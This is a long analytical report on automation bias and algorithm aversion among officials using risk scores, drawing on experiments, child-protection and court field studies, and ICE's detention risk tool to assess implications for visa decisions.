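In the earlier invented example, a wrong score raised case workers' error rate from 20% to 35%. If a wrong warning from a colleague raised it by the same amount, the software's effect would be 15 percentage points compared with no advice, but zero compared with the colleague's warning. An applicant whom the office wrongly refuses because of the score is still harmed, even if a colleague's warning would have led to the same refusal.

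Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following software more readily than a person, because earlier experiments on criminal justice had compared advice from software with no advice at all. Those experiments couldn't show whether people were reacting to an algorithm or just to a number from an apparent authority. The right comparison depends on what the software replaces. If a ministry replaces an intelligence unit's written warnings with an automated rating, the software should be compared with human advice. If it adds a rating where case workers had none, the experiment needs a group that sees no advice.

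The teacher task also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't establish which participants were wrong. Anyone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a strong reason to follow the score, whoever had produced it, but about nine in ten participants did not follow it. If the claim was true, they gave the score too little weight, though not because of algorithm aversion, since they treated the consultants the same way. But they may have doubted the claim, or reasonably thought that a description of a teacher's past performance was worth more than a forecast.

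Participants who dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the worst score nor the worst evaluation, are a rough substitute for the missing group. In the first experiment, 11.2% of those with software advice and 7.1% of those with consultants' advice made this choice, not far below the share who followed the score. Some may have weighed both pieces of information carefully and others may have clicked at random, but either way the score seems to have had little influence of its own. Strong deference is therefore unlikely *in this task*, where participants saw a clear written warning beside the score and had nothing else to read.

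### Police officers and advice they already agree with

*Just like I thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' intuitive judgement and others contradicted it, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched. *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023), a summary by ALGOPOL, a Dutch research project on algorithms in the police, adds that officers kept to their own judgement even when the system prompted them to do otherwise. Explanations made no difference to trust. They also did not lead to better decisions in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later predictive policing experiment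 with retired officers and lay people.

This pattern differs from automation bias. Selten and colleagues argue that officers who trust their own judgement can correct the software's mistakes but are unlikely to correct a mistake they share.

It doesn't follow that the officers were being unreasonable. Following advice that you already agree with takes no trust at all, and whether it is sensible to reject the rest depends on how accurate each side is. Take an officer who is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and software that is right 70% of the time, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong:

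officer right, software wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

officer wrong, software right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Suppose an officer decides yes-or-no cases correctly 80% of the time, the software does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 38% of cases, and the officer is right in 63% of those disagreements, so the officer should always ignore the software. If the software were right 90% of the time, they would disagree in 26% of cases and the officer would be right in only 31% of those, so the officer should follow the software. Overriding the software would be good judgement in the first case but algorithm aversion in the second. An experiment with invented recommendations can therefore show that officers resist advice, but not whether they are wrong to do so, which depends on how accurate the software would be.

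For visas, the worry is that a risk rating could reduce the checks a case worker makes without visibly changing the outcome. Suppose a case worker already doubts an applicant, Nadia, because she has never travelled to Britain, and then sees her red rating. They would have refused her anyway, so the rating doesn't affect the refusal figures, but it may make them sure enough not to ring her school.

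### Friend or enemy?

Military experiments come closest to measuring automation bias directly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each.

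In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change their mind. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers varied at random whether it was right. They described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

People changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their grasp of it. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with about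 18% for people who had got them all right.

These figures measure switching, however, which is not the same as automation bias. Someone who changes a wrong answer after hearing the right one has used the software as intended. A rise and fall in switching as knowledge of AI increases could reflect changes in gullibility, in openness to good advice, or in both.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, partly separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

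The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These headline percentages understate the problem because their denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. In a regression that used only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the figures were 18.2% for the public (95% interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

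Even these figures are probably too low as a measure of how often wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, because on some trials the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. If first answers in these rounds were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, 52% for the public and 77% for cadets, wrong advice led the public to abandon roughly 35% of their correct answers and the cadets about 11%. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

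The paper's other comparison needs more caution. It reports algorithm aversion, meaning that the participant rejected correct advice, in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The paper says that it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its total of 1,592 trials is too high for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind. The reported rates therefore seem to include many trials in which participants were right to begin with and sensibly kept their answer when the AI agreed. The true rate of aversion must be lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the published totals.

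The aircraft task is still good evidence that wrong advice from software can make people give up correct answers that they could have checked. The young adults and the cadets switched answers about as often for a human analyst as for the AI. The gap was about one percentage point among the young adults and less than half a point among the cadets, and neither was significant. By the definition used in the Dutch experiments, which compares advice from software with advice from a person, the aircraft task also showed hardly any automation bias, even though the AI's wrong advice did real harm to participants' accuracy.

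The difference between cadets and civilians is harder to interpret. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been properly tested. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, were mostly male, all attended one American academy, and took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and accept that they can't prove the training made the difference. A ministry would be rash to cite the study as proof that a training course will protect its visa staff.

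### A human check on a biased tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether a human decision-maker prevents discrimination by software in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision Making*. The 1,411 participants, who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated.

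Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality, and human oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission summary, warns that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

The rest of the evidence for deference is less clear. An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", following it in 55% of cases. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, people who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, so a rate of 55% would mean that it had only a little influence. It must have had some, because the fair AI reduced gender bias.

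The result is better evidence of a check that doesn't discriminate between good and bad advice than of automation bias. If people follow a tool at the same rate whatever its quality, the outcome is a simple blend:

bias in the decisions = (share that follow the tool × the tool's bias) + (share that don't × the humans' own bias)

Suppose a hiring tool favours men by 20 percentage points and recruiters working alone favour them by 10. If half the decisions follow the tool, the final bias is 15 points. This is worse than if the recruiters had never seen the tool, but the employer could still claim that human oversight works, because the final bias is lower than the tool's own. It is lower only because the recruiters mixed the tool's bias with their own smaller one, not because they caught any biased recommendations. To act as a safeguard, they would have to follow a fair tool more often than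 a biased one.

The failure to reduce nationality bias matters especially in immigration, where officials may lawfully consider nationality in some decisions. A visa officer who notices that a tool marks applicants down for their nationality may think it is working as intended, whereas a recruiter would have at least some reason to think it is faulty.

Human corrections can also make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which involving a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

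### Are experts safer?

Differences between participants may explain these mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. They argue that the bias is weaker when experts do tasks in their own field.

The count doesn't quite hold up. The list behind the nine includes one study twice, which leaves eight. The survey then sorts the studies with automation bias into groups that add up to ten, because two that were missing from the list appear there. Eight, nine or ten would all be defensible, and the pattern matters more than the total:

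- Five studies used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for money, on problems that had nothing to do with their lives, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two used experts such as medical students, but on tasks that weren't part of their work.
- Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias.
- All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

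Of seven studies in which experts did something like their real job, three found at least some automation bias. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that expertise protects people. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than judging whether something is true now, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. A tally also gives small studies the same weight as large ones, even though a small study can easily miss a real effect. One of the four studies that didn't find the bias, by De-Arteaga and her colleagues, looked at child-protection staff in a working agency rather than a laboratory.

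It is also unclear which group visa staff resemble. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers over-rely on AI because they want to finish as many tasks as possible and have no stake in the answers. Professional case workers know the rules, and most presumably care about getting decisions right. But a junior case worker with a daily target also has a strong reason to hurry. And a case worker who rarely learns that a refusal was wrong can spend ten years in the job without getting better at spotting wrongful refusals.

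### What a short task leaves out

Feedback may be the biggest difference between these experiments and an immigration office. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 crowd workers played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map while software suggested where to drill. Players relied on the software about as much as its accuracy deserved, showing neither automation bias nor aversion. They had no expertise, so they should have done badly if expertise is what counts. But the game showed them how much oil they had found after every click, so they could quickly learn whether the suggestions were any good. A case worker who refuses an applicant gets no such feedback. The players' stated opinions of the software also matched its accuracy less closely than their behaviour did, which is another reason not to rely on staff surveys.

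Mistakes are also far too common in these experiments. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and every participant in the Dutch experiments saw a score that conflicted with the written evidence. If a visa rating were wrong once in 100 files, a case worker who handles 40 files a day would see a wrong one every two or three days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also expect that deference could grow as officials get used to software that performs well. The cadets' survey took 12 minutes, which is too short for participants to become complacent.

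The Dutch participants also had all the evidence in one small table, so they could hardly miss the warning, even if they underrated it. In a visa file, the equivalent warning might be a line on the fourth page of a bank statement, and a case worker who trusts a green rating may never read that far. Such experiments therefore provide very little evidence about omission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors at all, because their participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

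Participants who overrode the score to save a fictional teacher's job also did not have to write a justification, fall behind on a target or worry about an inquiry if she turned out badly. If case workers follow ratings mainly because disagreeing is slow and risky, they could ignore a score in a survey but follow it at work.

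## Field evidence from child protection, courts and employment services

Officials who use risk scores at work face queues, supervisors and fear of blame, which experiments leave out. The best evidence on how they behave comes from child protection agencies in the United States. These agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. Staff have a few minutes to choose whether to send an investigator, and in some counties they see a risk score from 1 to 20 before they decide.

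### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county over 17 months. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and looked up each family's history. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

The researchers randomised households so that teams could see the score for some families but not for others. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The score represented the predicted chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years, which was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The software calculated the score almost entirely from old records that the teams could look up anyway, and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but did not require them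 to. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose families had a visible score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The evidence that the tool protected children is therefore encouraging but not overwhelming. One of the tool's developers led the wider research programme that included the trial.

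The teams did not simply follow the score once they could see it. The investigation rate hardly varied with the score in either group, and the total number of investigations didn't change. There were good reasons to depart from the score, since some allegations require an investigation by law whatever the family's history, and the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year.

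The teams did choose different families to investigate, though. When the teams could see the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the teams could not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to slightly less harm afterwards, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

Grimon and Mills suggest that a score could improve even decisions that don't follow it, because a ready-made summary of the family's past left the teams more time to think about the new allegation. Notes from meetings with a score mentioned siblings or custody about four percentage points more often, and the same was true of words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history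 would have done as well.

The trial is good evidence against the general claim that officials copy whatever score they see. It doesn't show that they are free of automation bias, because nobody knows which scores were wrong, and a team could ignore most scores but still defer to a few wrong ones.

The teams did move towards the score in one group, low-scoring Black children. Without the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other low-scoring children. With it, they investigated both at similar rates. The score may have corrected a prejudice. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, which is too few to tell whether wrongly low scores led the teams to leave some children in danger.

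### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

The Colorado trial had no scores that researchers knew to be wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some. The county introduced a risk score for its hotline staff in August 2016. For over a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one. Researchers could later recalculate the correct score and compare the two.

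Staff in Allegheny responded to the tool. County rules required a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigation if a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home. According to a later analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 65% of the cases that met this threshold, and afterwards they investigated 77%. For all other cases, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

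Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. In their first analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. Staff who relied on the screen alone would have treated the two groups alike, so the gap in investigation rates is strong evidence against widespread omission errors.

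Scores that were too high are a harder test of staff's judgement, especially where the error triggered the rule about supervisors. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the screen flagged for a supervisor's approval and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they seem to have recognised some of the mistakes. But correctly flagged families really were at higher risk, so this comparison doesn't show whether false flags still led to unnecessary investigations. That would require comparing the falsely flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag.

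The later analysis made that comparison, and its estimates imply that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a score that was too high produced a false flag. The families investigated because of a false flag also seemed less likely to need services, as one would expect if staff were making commission errors. But there were only 41 false flags, and the result (p = 0.02) did not meet the 1% threshold that the researchers had set. They describe it as a slight tendency towards automation bias, which seems fair.

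Both results could be true. Staff may have resisted false flags more often than correct ones and still investigated some families only because they were flagged.

The researchers could partly predict from a case's details whether its score would be wrong, so the fault was not random, and the affected families may have differed in ways that staff could see. Most of the cases that wrongly lacked a flag still showed a fairly high score, so staff did not often see a screen that was badly wrong.

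They could also open the original records, which were still correct when the score was wrong, and many had learned the job before the tool arrived. These advantages may not last or exist elsewhere. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without scores. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, since the newcomers may have had less to add. But an office that introduces a score today could lose its most independent staff as they retire.

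The first version of the tool predicted new reports to the hotline as well as removals from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that later versions dropped the prediction of new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Staff who dismissed a high score from the first version may therefore have been right even when the software had calculated it correctly.

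### What the staff talked about

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 41 filmed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score, but only after they had formed a first view of the case. Unlike decisions recorded in a database, the transcripts can show what people thought of the score.

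The staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling ones useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score matched the team's view, they took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. When it didn't match, they usually explained it away, arguing, for example, that the software gave too much weight to the past or couldn't take into account that a parent had recently stopped drinking.

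The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a team uneasy about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Both changes seem sensibly cautious, though whether they were correct can't be judged from the transcripts. Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly linked.

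Like the officers in the Dutch police experiment, these teams were unlikely to notice a mistake they shared with the software. The timing of the score probably mattered as well, because a score that arrives after the discussion can't anchor it. The staff also knew that researchers were filming them, which may have made them keener to show independent judgement.

One team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". This is a single remark, but it fits the theory that people may follow a score to avoid trouble, even if they don't believe it.

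The colour used to display a risk score may itself affect decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where the screen showed a score, a risk category and a colour from green to red. They compared cases just below and just above the points where the category changed. Cases just inside the "very high" category, shown in red, were more likely to lead to an investigation than nearly identical cases shown in orange. Most other colour changes made no difference, but the change from "very low" to "low" was unexpectedly associated with fewer investigations.

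That mixed pattern could be partly chance, and the paper has other problems. It describes comparing morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but later reports that unreliable time records made that comparison impossible. The same caution applies to its finding that the tool had modest effects that faded over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the similar tool in the Colorado trial. The red-label result is still worth following up, because visa staff often see a colour too.

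### Judges who override

Research on courts gives more reason to worry about bad overrides. Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised evaluation in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the score in only some cases. On average, seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. Grimon and Mills point out that the study covered only one judge, who may not be typical.

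Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk assessment in sentencing, defendants with high scores tended to get longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. But judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because of their age. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may accept the forecast and still impose a short sentence. The judge then has a different aim from the tool, so the override isn't a sign of algorithm aversion.

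Overrides can also be unfair. In Kentucky, Albright found that the racial gap in detention before trial grew after the state required judges to consider a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate rating when the defendant was black. The second is close to selective adherence.

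In later work, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score and found that a recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient even when the underlying risk was about the same. The likely reason is that the recommendation protects a judge from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. In visa work, a green rating could similarly protect a case worker who grants a visa, while a red rating would make granting it harder to defend.

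Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that about 90% of the judges they studied in bail cases did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, so the exact shares depend on their method. Even so, an immigration office can't assume that encouraging its staff to override more often will fix its decisions.

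The closest court evidence on *wrong* recommendations comes from Maryland, where people, not software, worked out the recommended sentence and sometimes made mistakes. Bushway and colleagues, whose study De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly too high. Officials may therefore correct errors in one direction and not the other. If case workers did the reverse, accepting false warnings but questioning false reassurances, applicants would bear most of the harm.

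### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases.

That figure limits how many of the software's mistakes the clerks could have corrected by overriding it, but it doesn't prove automation bias on its own. If the software chose the wrong profile for 10% of people, the clerks corrected at most about 6% of the mistakes (0.58 ÷ 10), even if every override was right. If it was wrong for only 1% of people, they could have corrected more than half.

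So the override rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how often the profiles were wrong. It could also understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who knew roughly how the software worked might have recorded someone's answers to produce the profile they wanted, and the system would not have counted that as an override.

### How immigration work compares

Officials in these settings worked under very different conditions. Four of them probably affect how much weight a score gets.

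| Setting | Cost of an override | Time per case | Information beyond the score | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child protection | Low, since the score was advisory | About 12 minutes in Douglas County, as a team | New allegation and full records | Investigations expose false alarms, and some missed cases return as new reports |
| Allegheny hotline | Low for most cases, but a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Enough to check the records | New allegation and full records | Much the same as in Colorado |
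| Bail courts | Little paperwork, but possible blame after a release | Often a few minutes | Charges, criminal record and lawyers' arguments | Only on released defendants |
| British visit visas | No formal override, since the current tool recommends no outcome | Roughly 9 to 18 minutes, usually alone | Application papers and sometimes an interview | Mostly on people who receive a visa |

The Allegheny results are the best hint that staff defer more to a tool when it is harder to override. The same staff used the same tool, and the clearest sign of automation bias appeared where they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. But the flag that triggered this requirement was also the tool's strongest warning, so staff may have followed it because it alarmed them. To separate the two explanations, a county would have to require approval for overriding a random selection of high scores but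 not the rest.

Visa and child protection decisions take a similar amount of time, but a visa case worker has a daily target and nobody else to object to the score. In child protection, a team of five discusses a case for twelve minutes, which is an hour of staff time, and any member can object. Haim and Vaithianathan think that group discussion makes the tool less likely to become the main decision-maker.

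The child protection teams also had an obvious reason to disagree with the software, because they had read the new allegation and knew the score didn't account for it. A visa case worker often doesn't know what the rating leaves out, so they can't easily tell whether their own reading of the papers justifies overriding it.

Child protection differs most from visa work in what happens after a false alarm. If a child protection team wrongly trusts a high score, an investigator visits the family. The visit can be frightening and intrusive, but it may also reveal that nothing is wrong. If a case worker wrongly refuses a visa because of a red rating, the refusal usually ends the inquiry. Commission errors should therefore be easier to discover in child protection than in visa work.

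Some immigration tasks resemble child protection. When officials use a score to decide whom to interview or which marriages to investigate, a high score leads them to gather more evidence, and the field trials are a reasonable guide if the staff have similar time and access to records. Visa decisions are more like bail decisions, but with no defence lawyer present. Immigration detention decisions are even closer to bail, and Hausman has studied what happened when the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) stopped recommending release. Asylum officers usually hear the claimant in person and may see an appeal court reverse their decision, so they get more information and feedback than most visa staff.

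None of these parallels accounts for the burden of proof, which falls on a visa applicant but not on a family reported to a hotline. The same degree of doubt that leads a social worker to visit a family can lead an officer to refuse a visa. A red rating could therefore do more harm in a visa office even if it influenced staff no more than it did in Colorado.

The agencies in these studies may also be unusually careful. The Colorado county trained its staff not to decide on the score alone and let researchers measure the results. Allegheny disclosed its own software fault. An immigration authority that gives its staff less training, or doesn't disclose its tool's mistakes, can't assume its case workers would do as well.

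## US immigration detention when the software stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed release as a possible recommendation from the software that advised its officers on whom to detain. This natural experiment is about the closest the evidence comes to a field trial on immigration officials, because the advice changed overnight while the officers and the people they arrested probably stayed much the same.

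An ICE officer decides whether someone stays in detention while a court considers deporting them, but has no say in whether they may remain in the country. The job resembles visa work in that an official who answers to a manager decides a foreign national's case with the software's advice on the screen.

### How the Risk Classification Assessment works

ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationally in January 2013, after an official review of immigration detention. The Obama administration hoped it would discourage officers from detaining people who posed little risk. The form has up to 178 questions and adds 15 to 30 minutes to each interview, according to DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department.

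Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe the steps. The officer records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or past torture, and checks whether the law requires detention. The software then calculates a danger score, mostly from criminal records in an FBI database, and a flight-risk score. The flight-risk score originally drew on family ties, a stable address, permission to work, a lawyer and years of residence. Each score becomes a rating of low, medium or high, and the software combines the two ratings into one of four recommendations:

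- detain without bond
- detain, but offer release on bond, a sum of money that the person forfeits by failing to appear
- leave the decision to a supervisor
- release

The officer can disagree with the software's recommendation but must give reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision. An officer who wants to release someone against the software's advice therefore has to write a justification and convince the supervisor.

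The law requires detention for some people, including those with certain convictions. For many others, regulations require ICE to decide case by case whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond. These detainees can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but getting a review can take weeks or months.

### What officers did with lenient advice

The inspector general's report includes a count of 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013, which shows what officials did after each recommendation.

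| Software's recommendation | Decisions | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, but offer bond | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| None (left to a supervisor) | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

DHS OIG put the overall override rate at 21.9%, but that figure includes cases with no recommendation to override. Without them, the rate is 26.8%. As the table shows, officials overrode 2% of recommendations to detain without bond and 72% of recommendations to offer bond. Of all overrides, 87% were harsher than the software's recommendation.

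ICE told the inspector general that after it changed the scoring and decision rules, the override rate fell to 7.6% for January to August 2014, and it presented this as an improvement. But an agency can reduce overrides without changing any decisions, by programming the software to recommend whatever officers already do. Recommendations to offer bond accounted for 94% of the overrides in 2012 and 2013, so ICE could have eliminated most of them by making fewer such recommendations. The inspector general pointed out that ICE was measuring whether the advice matched decisions officers would make anyway.

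Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, found that ICE had changed the scoring rules to reduce overrides by supervisors. It altered the points for certain offences and the thresholds for each risk level, so some characteristics that had counted as low danger now counted as moderate. In February 2015, under Obama, the software stopped recommending bond. ICE also gave community ties less weight in the flight-risk score and gave more weight to factors such as the date of entry or an overstayed visa. Someone with a settled family life could therefore receive a worse rating than before on the same facts.

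In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied officers' recorded disagreements with the software, using data on 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of it. Under a version in use around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with the recommendation in 32.6% of cases rated low-danger and 17.8% of those rated high-danger. Under a version in use from 2015 to 2016, these rates fell to 20.3% and 1.7%.

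Koulish and Calvo divide the gap between low and high ratings into a part that recorded differences between the cases can explain and a remainder, which they call punitive bias. The remainder grew from 4.7 percentage points in the earlier version to 9.9 in the later one. The term is too strong, because the remainder could also reflect good reasons that the data don't record. A disagreement in a low-danger case also doesn't always mean that the officer wanted a harsher outcome, since the officer may have wanted to release someone whom the software recommended detaining because of a high flight risk. The inspector general's table shows that most overrides in the early period were harsher, but it doesn't establish this for 2016.

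The paper's evidence that politics influenced officers is suggestive. Their disagreement with the later version of the software rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the software's rules hadn't changed. In late September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers had been disagreeing in about 26% of cases rated low for danger, and over the next two days the rate was 43.5% and then 53.1%. Two days of data is limited evidence, and the paper's test of the endorsement is only just statistically significant. Still, a steady opinion of the software's accuracy wouldn't produce swings like these.

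### The change of 5 June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured what happened when the release recommendation disappeared. He used regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump at a known date. People who saw an ICE officer on the Friday before the change should have been much like those who saw one on the Wednesday after it, so without the change their chances of release should have been about the same. The method fits one trend to the decisions before the date and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the two at that date, so a gradual decline in releases over the spring would not show up as a gap.

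Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. For every 1,000 decisions, about 50 people who would previously have been released stayed in detention.

The gap would also include the effect of anything else that changed on the same day. A general hardening of policy after Trump took office in January wouldn't cause a sudden drop in June. But if headquarters had emailed officers on 5 June telling them to detain more people, the effect would look exactly like that of the software.

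After the change, the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode this advice only slightly more often than before, and when they ordered a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. If officers had been deciding independently of the software, they would have kept releasing about one person in ten, and overrides would have risen sharply. The advice must therefore have affected some decisions, unless officers received another instruction at the same time.

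Hausman found that before June 2017, officers overrode the software's recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. He knows of no other setting where officials follow a risk tool's detention advice so completely. In one study of criminal courts that he cites, by contrast, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

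### Fewer referrals to supervisors

When ICE removed the release recommendation on 5 June, it also changed the flight-risk scores and made the software refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. Hausman says he can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

The drop in referrals may explain much of the fall that Hausman found. In the inspector general's figures for 2012 and 2013, the software recommended release in under 1% of cases, and 63% of all releases came from cases in which it made no recommendation. The software had changed several times by 2017, so these proportions may no longer have held. For example, if it referred 15 in every 100 cases to a supervisor just before the change, and supervisors released a third of them, five people would have been released this way. If referrals then fell to five in 100 and officers detained everyone in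 the other ten cases, fewer than two would have been released. That alone would account for about two-thirds of the fall, even if nobody had followed a recommendation to release.

This would still be an effect of the software on human decisions, but it would come more from ICE replacing a blank with "detain" than from removing "release". A visa office could do something similar by sending fewer applications for a fresh review and attaching a firm recommendation to the rest.

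### Trust, obedience or preference

Officers rejected most of the software's lenient advice, which they would have followed if they had trusted it too much in general. General automation bias therefore doesn't fit their decisions. They may have trusted the software too much only when it recommended detention, which would be a narrower form of the bias.

After June 2017, the software's recommendation to detain someone deserved very little trust. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people arrested would abscond or commit a crime if released, and that the software recommends detention for all 50 of them and for 42 of the others. This is the best possible result for a tool that recommends detaining 92 of the 100, yet only 54% of those 92 are a real risk, compared with 50% of everyone arrested. Officers who understood this should have relied on the recommendation much less than before, but officers hardly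 changed how often they followed it.

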